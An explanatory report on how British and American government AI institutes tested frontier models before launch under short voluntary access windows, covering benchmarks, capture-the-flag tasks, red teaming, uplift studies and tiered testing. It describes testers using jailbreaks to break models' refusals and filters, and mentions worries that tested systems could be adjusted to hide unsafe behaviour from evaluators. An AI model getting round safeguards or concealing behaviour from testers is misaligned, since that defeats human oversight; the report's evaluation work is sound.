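# Short Pre-Launch Testing Windows and the Choice of AI Misuse Evaluations by Government Institutes

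## The government institutes and the kinds of test they run

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Until 2023, most of this work happened inside the companies that built the models. Since then, two government bodies, one British and one American, have tested some of the most capable models before launch under voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave them access to each model for a limited time before launch. This testing window runs from first access until the model's release or the deadline for findings. In late 2024, the two bodies published their first joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Much of their testing was misuse evaluation, which checks whether a model could help a person cause harm, for instance with a biological weapon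 or a cyberattack. One possible explanation is that the short windows left time for little else, but there are others, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

### Two institutes without powers of compulsion

The British government created the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 by making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. It had launched the Taskforce that spring with an initial £100 million. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute also got priority access to the government's research computers. The department had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than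 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). They had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and its technology chief. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the same initials, and announced another £120 million in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

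The American counterpart started in the same weeks with much less money. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has long written technical standards. Its job was to help develop standards for testing AI models and to provide places where researchers could test them, in support of an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. Congress set aside $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British budget at around ten times the American one. That ratio is rough because it compares a founding investment with a single year's budget, but the gap had hardly changed two years later. ABC News's *Staff at the US center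 for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) put the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. The US body has changed its name twice, in 2025 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It now has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

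Neither institute could order a company to submit a model or block its launch, and they could ask for more time with a model but not insist on it. When the UK institute was founded, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that it "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The position has changed little since. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without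 letting UK AISI test it first, although American testers had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

### What the tests measure and what they need

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the fullest public account of the methods. It uses "evaluation" for several quite different activities, which vary widely in the people and preparation they require.

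The simplest kind of test is a long list of questions that a machine scores. Ilott and Leung describe asking a model hundreds of questions to get a quick reading of its capabilities. In biology, for example, the questions test whether the model can give instructions for a procedure, work out why a step went wrong and coach somebody through it. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. Open-ended answers tell the testers more but need more preparation. A domain expert writes a rubric listing what a right or partly right answer must contain, and a language model grades each answer against it. The testers then compare these grades with those of human experts and adjust the grading instructions. They can do nearly all of this work before the new model arrives. However, an exam is a poor imitation of how anybody would use the model. The AI Security Institute treats the scores as an indication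 of what red teaming and studies with human participants would find, and warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

In an agent task, the model has to do something, usually over many steps. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers wrap it in a scaffold of software tools it can call, a procedure for prompting it again after each step, and error handling that helps it recover from failures. The test then measures how far the model gets unaided. Tests made up of software or AI development tasks are called autonomy evaluations, and they address a concern other than misuse, that a model good at such work might speed up AI research itself. Setting up agent tasks takes engineering work. Someone has to build each environment, decide what counts as finished, and divide tasks that are too hard for current models into milestones so that testers can still learn something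 from a failed run. When UK AISI wrote its account, it had not decided whether to focus on narrow tasks or on larger, more realistic ones.

Capture-the-flag challenges are agent tasks in a format used in hacking competitions. The testers hide a short string, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model must find it. A program can score each run without a rubric by checking whether the model returned the string. The challenges measure cyber skills at whatever difficulty the author chooses. Security specialists have to write them, and testers need many of them. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another, so a poor result in one is weak evidence about the rest.

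In expert red teaming, a specialist works with the model in an open-ended session. The expert may follow the set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a goal as loose as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model will get with it. This measures how the model behaves with a knowledgeable person who can rephrase, object and follow up, which no fixed list of questions can reproduce. The scenarios can be reused, but experts must spend time on each new model, so red teaming usually covers a narrower range than the automated tests, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. TIME reported that the British testers, who worked through the companies' own computers, agreed not to type classified information into the models, so they asked about harmless viruses when they would have liked to ask about dangerous ones. Irving reasoned that a model able to give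 detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

In an uplift study, some participants do a task with the model's help, others do it with existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare how well they do. Ilott and Leung liken the design to a randomised controlled trial, with novices or computer science undergraduates standing in for the users of concern. Of all these methods, it comes closest to measuring whether the AI makes a person more able to do harm, and testers use it to judge what scores should worry them on tests that are easier to run. It is also the hardest to arrange. The organisers need harmless tasks that are still informative about harm, and participants with the right level of expertise. They also have to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they get, and how to motivate them.

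A safeguard evaluation tests the developer's defences. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and filters may catch others. Testers try to get round both with tricks known as jailbreaks. Rerunning known jailbreaks takes little preparation, but finding new ones takes skilled attackers who study the particular model. When UK AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks worked, as Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's report that May. A basic jailbreak takes little work, and one success proves that the safeguard can be broken. Showing that a safeguard is strong is much harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the attackers did not try hard enough.

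### Elicitation, and the difference between one attempt and ten

Capability tests are lopsided in the same way. Success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may be incapable, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. The usual methods, according to the AI Security Institute, are rewording the prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards so that it stops refusing, and building a better scaffold.

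A model can score zero on a hacking challenge because the scaffold, the testers' software around the model, cuts off a long output before the line it needs. If the testers fix the scaffold, the same model can find the flag. The first score reflected the software more than the model, and anyone who took it as the model's limit would underestimate the danger, since a determined attacker can keep improving the setup after launch. It is therefore safer to read a capability score as the minimum a model can do. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might reach.

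Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the scores will be too high, so they use separate tasks for tuning and testing. Testers also usually run a reference model, one already on the market, through the same tests to see what the new model adds. If they have already tuned their prompts and tools for the reference model but have barely begun on the new one, they will understate the gain.

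The plainest form of elicitation is to let the model try again, and it has its own notation. Pass@1 is the chance that the model succeeds on a single attempt, which testers estimate by running the task several times and averaging. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

Pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so Pass@10 is about 65%. An evaluator could honestly report either 10% or 65% for the same model and task.

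That formula is for one task, but a published figure is more often an average over many tasks, and models with the same average Pass@1 of 10% can be quite different. If a model has a 10% chance on every task, its average Pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its Pass@10 is still 10%. The gap between the two figures is therefore a clue to whether the failures were bad luck or inability. Which figure matters more depends on the threat. Somebody attacking a server can let the model try ten times and keep the attempt that works, whereas somebody following its advice in a laboratory can't easily tell which of ten answers is right, and each wrong one wastes time and material.

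### Why these tests?

The joint tests of late 2024 centred on biology, cyber, software tasks and safeguards. These are not all strictly misuse tests, because the software tasks evaluate autonomy. None of the four is an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model deceives people, resists oversight or acts outside its instructions, even though the British founding paper had named the ability to deceive human operators as something to evaluate. The four also leave out persuasion and other effects on society, which the same paper had named. Did the testers choose these four areas because they lacked time?

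There are three possible explanations for why the institutes mostly tested for misuse. The most obvious is that testers were short of time before launch, so they used established evaluations, meaning tests whose tasks, scoring and software existed before access began, and most of those were about misuse. The second is that governments set up the institutes to look at grave risks, some of which only a state has the secret knowledge to test for, and the testers would have picked biology and cyber however long they had. The third is that the science was limited. A test that asks a model to find a hidden flag is easy to score, but evaluators had no test for deception that they trusted as much, and extra weeks with a model would not have produced one. AI Security Institute staff mentioned all three factors, writing of tight timelines, of choosing the critical risks where government has special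 expertise, and of a science that is still new. The explanations can also be true together. An institute might build its biology tests first because of its mandate and then have little else ready when a testing window opens. The short window would then explain why the list of subjects stayed short, and the mandate would explain what was on it. The explanations differ on whether a longer window would have added new subjects or only let the testers go deeper into the same four.

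## What the voluntary deals gave the testers, and for how long

The developers decided when the institutes got a model, in what form, and for how long. Governments announced the access deals between June 2023 and August 2024, and none of the announcements set a minimum length for a testing window.

### Sunak's promise and the fight over weights

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME reported that each agreed to let the British government test his company's latest models before release, which made Britain the first country to have such an arrangement with the leading developers. In June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated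 that wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. The wording was loose enough that a company could arguably honour "priority access" by giving the government access ahead of other users on launch day.

A small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the government had obtained. It asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own secure computers, study what happens inside it, retrain it, and keep testing for as long as they like without needing the developer to keep a connection open. The companies would not consider handing them over. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised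 that they could do the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

The institute had to test models on the companies' own computers, where the companies might watch. Some researchers worried that a company that saw the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and in exchange the testers promised not to type in anything classified.

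Irving told TIME that ruling out dangers with more confidence would take experiments that only the labs could run, given the institute's level of access. In early 2025 the institute also lacked the equipment and expertise to examine weights, though Irving said it would ask for the weights again if it needed them. Both the length and the kind of access therefore limited the tests, and a longer window on the same terms would not have removed the second limit.

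### Bletchley, and the models that UK AISI did not get

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement from the session on testing, which ten companies and eleven governments attended, counting the European Union as one. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that testing should happen before and after deployment. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak presented this as the end of letting companies "mark their own homework". But the statement did not commit any company to hand over a particular model, or to do so a certain number of days before launch. Governments took responsibility for ensuring that outsiders tested models "developed within their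 countries", which gave Britain little claim on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, both American companies. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as legally non-binding.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported, according to China Daily, that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a release because of the tests, and they urged the institute to work faster. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered by pointing to what the companies had agreed to. The companies' question about the length of the tests suggests that the deal did not include a fixed testing period.

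In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the institute any time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The following month the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) repeated that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had asked for. The article cited "recent reporting", so it doesn't independently confirm Politico's account.

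The government's account was more positive. In May 2024, UK AISI wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promised details later. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can negotiate in good faith about testing its next model while launching the current one untested. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, which fits Politico's exception for DeepMind. By January 2025, the institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

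### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each gave US AISI a framework for receiving "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

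In its announcement, NIST did not state how long before release the access would begin, what makes a model "major", or whether the testers would get the finished version. It described what the institute would test only as "a range of risk areas". It also did not say whether testers would reach the model through an interface or hold a copy, and it mentioned no right to delay a launch. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The missing start date matters most for planning a study, because without it the institute could not know in advance whether a three-week test would fit.

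### How long testers had

The two joint tests of late 2024 are the best-documented cases of government testing under these deals, but the institutes' overviews do not give the length of access. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* state only that the institutes tested the models "during a limited period of pre-deployment access" and gave each developer the findings before release.

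Figures for testing time come from private testers and from inside OpenAI. METR, an independent organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long software tasks, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. METR did not say how long it had access to o3, another OpenAI model of that year. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, METR said it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple agent scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

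The Washington Post gave the fullest account of a company's own testing schedule in a July 2024 story carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and invited staff to the launch party before testing began. The company's testers fitted their evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees. A member of the testing team said the week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

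Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that the time had shrunk. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), published by Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says the period was sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It adds that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Both articles summarise the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate each other.

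| Model | Tester | Time before release, or time spent testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government institutes** | | | |
| Claude 3 (2024) | UK AISI | No access before release | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period", no number | NIST |
| o1 (December 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period", no number | NIST |
| Gemini Ultra | UK AISI | Tested before release, length not reported | TIME |
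| **Private testers** | | | |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week, on an earlier version | METR |
| o3 (2025) | METR | "Relatively short time", no number | Briefly |
| **Company staff, or staff and outsiders together** | | | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Safety evaluators, not named | Six months | City AM |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's own team | One week of testing | Sun Journal |
| Recent OpenAI models (as of April 2025) | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week | City AM; *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |

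These times do not all measure the same thing. METR's week with GPT-4.5 ran from first access to launch. For GPT-4o, an internal OpenAI team spent a week on its tests, after weeks of preparation and with an earlier version already checked.

### Why the windows were short

A developer keeps adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so outside testers rarely get both plenty of time and the finished model. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They had to rewrite their prompts and add ways for the model to recover from errors, which must have taken some of their testing time. They warned that a better version might score higher, and the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeats that an updated version might give different results. Earlier access would have given them more time, but with a version even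 further from the one released to the public. Some developers have since dealt with part of this problem by supplying several versions. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one.

The launch date that ends the testing window is a business decision. OpenAI's leaders chose May for GPT-4o before testing had started, and the testers worked backwards from that date. Competition makes such dates hard to move, since a company that holds back a finished model for two months gives its rivals two extra months. City AM attributed the shorter schedules of 2025 to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from press reports and the companies have not confirmed it.

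There was also no legal duty to counter the commercial pressure. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little unless the testers can block a launch or impose conditions on it, as medicines regulators can. Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. UK AISI's officials had concluded from the dispute over weights that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. An institute in that position can ask for another two weeks of testing, but it has to weigh that against the risk of losing access to the next model.

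### How well "days or weeks" fits the government institutes

It is reasonable to infer that the government institutes had days or weeks for the two joint tests, but people who write about pre-deployment testing often treat this as established. The reports above give testing times only for OpenAI models, and the first joint test was of an Anthropic model. The outside groups that had "just days" in 2025 may have included the institutes, but neither summary of the Financial Times report names the groups.

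If US AISI received the upgraded Sonnet only after NIST announced the American agreements on 29 August 2024, it had less than eight weeks to test the model and report its findings to Anthropic, which released it on 22 October, 54 days after the announcement. The same calculation for o1 gives 98 days, which is too long to rule out much. The calculation doesn't apply to UK AISI, whose arrangements with the companies dated from 2023.

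The British institute's description of its methods is better evidence. The AI Security Institute wrote that delivering rigorous evaluations to "tight timelines" was a key challenge, particularly before deployment, and that it was piloting a three-tier system to cope. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert red teaming. A serious finding at that stage leads to full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. In sequence, the three tiers would take more than a month. If the institute usually had months with a model, it would have less reason to reserve the slower tests for models that raise concerns, although it might do so anyway because those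 tests are expensive.

The institutes therefore seem more likely to have had weeks than days. A window of only a few days is possible, but the evidence for it comes from other testers' experience. By the institute's own estimates, a few days would have been enough only for automated tests, which would strongly support the claim that time forced the choice of tests. Four or five weeks would have left room for expert red teaming and perhaps a small uplift study, so the testers would have had a real choice about how to spend the time.

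## The case that short access decided what was tested

People who think short access decided the choice of tests start from the launch date, which the developer sets and the institutes can't move. Testing has to be finished before then. The testers spend some days connecting the model to their own software and finding out what is broken, and further days at the end checking the results and writing them up early enough for the developer to act. In the days that remain, they get the most out of existing tests that a computer can score. They also need other models' results for comparison, which is another reason to reuse tests. Each step of this argument is plausible, and the institutes' own documents support most of them.

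### Where the days go

Testers were still complaining of short windows in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the voluntary system. He thought windows were short because testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side".

The full technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the best account of what happens during a testing window. US AISI and UK AISI describe four steps. Staff first ran preliminary versions of the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments before running the full evaluations. Last, they reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs, and wrote the report. So three of the four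 steps were preparation or checking, although most of the tests already existed.

The faults were ordinary. UK AISI's Python tool kept timing out because the institute had changed its own testing infrastructure. In some cyber runs the model found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, so staff had to find those runs and count them as successes. Some software tasks did not get the intended number of attempts, and staff could not always tell whether a technical fault or the model had caused an "incomplete" run. A new test would probably have had more such faults, and nobody would have had the chance to find them earlier on another model.

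The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days to run, but one to two weeks from start to finish. If "a few days" means three working days, checking and reporting take up roughly 40% to 70% of the total time.

UK AISI responded by doing as much of the work as it could before access began. Staff research and design the tests, then document, review and approve the experiments before they start connecting the new model. They also draft the report in advance, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. They leave the final prompts and settings open because they can only tune those on the model itself. The institute gives time pressure as its reason for working this way, which is the most direct evidence for the time explanation. It might have done the same with longer windows, since researchers in other fields also register their plans in advance, to stop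 themselves from choosing an analysis after they have seen the results. But a team that needs an approved plan before access begins cannot easily add a test that somebody thinks of after seeing the model.

Existing tests also make it easier to compare a new model with older ones. UK AISI periodically runs its automated suites on public models to have baselines ready. The Sonnet report compares the new model with up to three reference models, all on the market before its launch. With an established test, staff can run the reference models before access begins and run only the new model during the window. With a new test, they need results from every model at once, and may have to rerun them all if they change the prompts partway through. Established tests often come with human scores too. The biology questions in the Sonnet report had answers from PhD-level experts, the American cyber challenges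 had records of how quickly the first human team solved each one, and METR had timed experts on many of the British software tasks. Collecting such figures for a new test would be a separate project.

Reuse is easiest to see in the safeguard tests. UK AISI had developed its main attack earlier, against the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it tuned none of its attacks on the new version. US AISI took its attacks from the public internet, its own red team and UK AISI, and changed them little or not at all. The first possible improvement US AISI listed was more time to develop jailbreaks. A good jailbreak usually depends on studying the particular model, so one would expect testers to skip this work when access is short.

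### Three tiers and the gates between them

In October 2024, the month the upgraded Sonnet came out, the AI Security Institute described a three-tier testing scheme it was piloting to cope with tight timelines. Under it, testers move to slower tests only if the faster ones give them a reason.

| Tier | What leads testers to start it | What they do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | A quick check for possible concerns | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
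| 2, standard | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier model in an area of concern | Manual elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, close reading of individual runs, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | A large jump in capability, or worrying findings in tier 2 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

Suppose the institute has a model for three weeks, or 15 working days. The first tier takes five to ten days and the second another five to ten, so testers can finish both only if at least one goes quickly. The third tier doesn't fit.

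UK AISI had much less time in at least one later case. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing company, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would barely be enough for the first tier. This was the year after the joint tests, so it doesn't show how long the windows for those tests were.

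The tiers save time because most models never reach the slow ones. But if a light test wrongly finds nothing, nobody starts the deeper test that would have corrected it. The institute itself raised this problem, calling it an open question how far testers can rely on one tier to stand in for the next. It also admitted that the light tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that testers have seen the best a model can do.

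A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that the light test misses a dangerous capability that the model really has, and d the chance that the deeper test would find it. If testers run the deeper test only after a positive light result, their chance of finding the capability is

(1 − m) × d

With invented figures of m = 0.3 and d = 0.95, the chance is about 67%, against 95% for testers who go straight to the deeper test. A perfect deeper test would raise the 67% only to 70%. The miss rate also depends on time, because testers in a hurry do less elicitation, and a badly set up model scores lower than it should. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators with more time can rerun, adapt and debug their tests, and are less likely to overlook a capability.

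The formula also suggests how a scheme for saving time could narrow the range of subjects. If a risk has no quick automated test, m is 1 and the chance of finding it is zero, however good the deeper test would have been, so the subject would drop out at the first gate. This is the strongest link between short windows and the list of subjects, but it depends on testers following the scheme strictly. The institute described the tiers as unfinished and as an ideal, and its staff departed from them in the Sonnet tests. They took a few hacking tasks that the model had failed in automated runs and worked through them by hand, giving hints and correcting its course, to find out how much help it would have needed. A strict gate would have left out this check for possible false negatives.

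The gate also stops being useful when models do too well. One of the organisers of a large biology trial, writing for METR (2026), noted that companies could once help rule out risks by showing that models scored below experts on biology benchmarks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Once every new model beats the experts, the test gives the same warning each time, so testers either move to the slow tiers for every launch, which the schedule doesn't allow, or learn to ignore the warning. This was less of a problem in 2024, when quick tests could still provide reassurance in some areas.

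Testers still use the basic idea. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's national AI evaluation institute for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. The institute recommends that they first identify which decision the work will inform and what result would change it, then start with lightweight tests and go deeper where they find a signal.

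### A time budget for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests

US AISI and UK AISI do not say how many days each test took, but they describe the American capability tests in enough detail to estimate the machine time. US AISI used three public test sets for these. LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions on practical biology, and US AISI's main results cover five of its eight parts, with 1,166 questions in all. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and the model attempted each one ten times. In MLAgentBench the model has to improve a machine-learning system, and US AISI ran nine such tasks five times each.

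| Test set | Runs for one model | Length of one run | All runs in sequence | All runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 1,166 questions | Not published; one minute assumed | About 19 hours | Minutes |
| Cybench | 40 × 10 = 400 attempts | Up to 100 messages; about 5 hours at the very worst | At most about 2,000 hours | At most about 5 hours |
| MLAgentBench | 9 × 5 = 45 attempts | Most under 4 hours | Up to about 180 hours | About 4 hours for most |

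The Cybench figures are upper limits that no real test would come near. US AISI cut off any command after three minutes and allowed one tool call per message, so an attempt would take five hours, plus the model's response time, only if all 100 messages ran a command to the limit. The MLAgentBench figure is closer to the time actually used. Each attempt could have lasted ten hours, but most finished within four. The new Sonnet's attempts used 73 minutes of tool time on average, or about 55 hours for all 45.

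Running 180 hours of tests one after another takes seven and a half days, enough to use up a short window, while running them in parallel can take an afternoon. The time needed depends on how many copies of the model the developer lets testers run at once. The evaluators who spoke to Axios in 2026 often had to share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap they soon reached, and could not finish large evaluations before launch. There is no public sign that the institutes faced such a cap in 2024. If they did, even ready-made tests would have had to share the limited days available, which would strengthen the time explanation.

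Without a cap, the budget is evidence both for and against the explanation. A team can run established tests in even the shortest window, but if three large test sets take about a day of machine time, testers could have added a fourth on a different subject without many more hours of it. To explain why they didn't, we have to look at staff time, because each extra test set needs people to adapt it, read its logs and check its scores. For the safeguard tests, UK AISI staff read at least 80 randomly chosen responses for nearly every combination of model, question set and attack, to check the automatic grader's judgments. US AISI staff graded 50 responses by hand to calibrate their own grader. UK AISI could not check the software tests as thoroughly. It did not inspect every run of the shorter tasks, and it acknowledged that the automatic scoring might have marked some acceptable answers wrong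 because of small formatting errors.

Preparation takes far more time than any of this. Ilott and Leung say building UK AISI's suites took "thousands of hours", which let staff run several testing exercises at once. With a few weeks' access, a team of a few dozen researchers can spend thousands of hours on a new suite only if it does nothing else. A single new task takes much less time, so short access explains the absence of new subjects better than the absence of a few new questions.

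### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A proper uplift study is at the other extreme. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total.

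Testers can shorten a machine test by running more copies of it, but adding participants doesn't shorten a trial like this much. Cells take time to grow, and participants had to grow them successfully before they could try to produce a virus. Laboratory space was also limited, so the organisers split the participants between morning and afternoon sessions. Nor could the organisers simply correct a mistake and start again. On the second day they found that too few people could pass the pipetting exercise meant as a warm-up, so they lowered the standard for moving on.

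Even eight weeks may have been too short. Only four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer periods. Participants also got new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through the trial, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

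The eight weeks were only part of the work, which according to METR took four people more than a year and included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. Companies typically have "days or few weeks" between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The author concluded that trials of this kind don't fit commercial schedules, and proposed running them perhaps twice a year to check whether results from the quick benchmarks used at each launch still mean what testers think they mean.

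Cost doesn't explain the preference for benchmarks nearly as well as short access does. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. The benchmark's advantage is that testers can run it on the next model the same week. METR also points out that this advantage may not last long, because models now "beat" most benchmarks within months.

The trial is a fair measure of what laboratory uplift studies need, but those are the slowest kind, and a smaller study done on computers might fit a window of a few weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that the models helped substantially. An institute with participants already recruited and tasks already approved could perhaps run something similar before a launch. Preparation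 would again be the hardest part, and the institute would have to keep volunteers waiting for a model without knowing when it would arrive.

### What one would expect to see

If time decided the choice of tests, the institutes should reuse the same suites from model to model, add few new tasks during any one window, and introduce most new tests between windows. Uplift studies should be rare before launch and more common on models that are already public. UK AISI was able to run such studies, which Ilott and Leung list among the institute's methods in 2024. When testers get more time, the mix should shift toward expert work and perhaps new subjects.

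The first three predictions do little to distinguish between the explanations. An institute with a year for every model would still reuse its suites, because it would want to compare each model with the last. Institutes may also write few new tasks because of the expense. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark would need software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Longer windows would not lower that price. Only the last prediction, that the mix of tests changes as institutes get more time, separates the time explanation from the others. Even that is hard to test, because the institutes also gained staff, money and experience over the same years.

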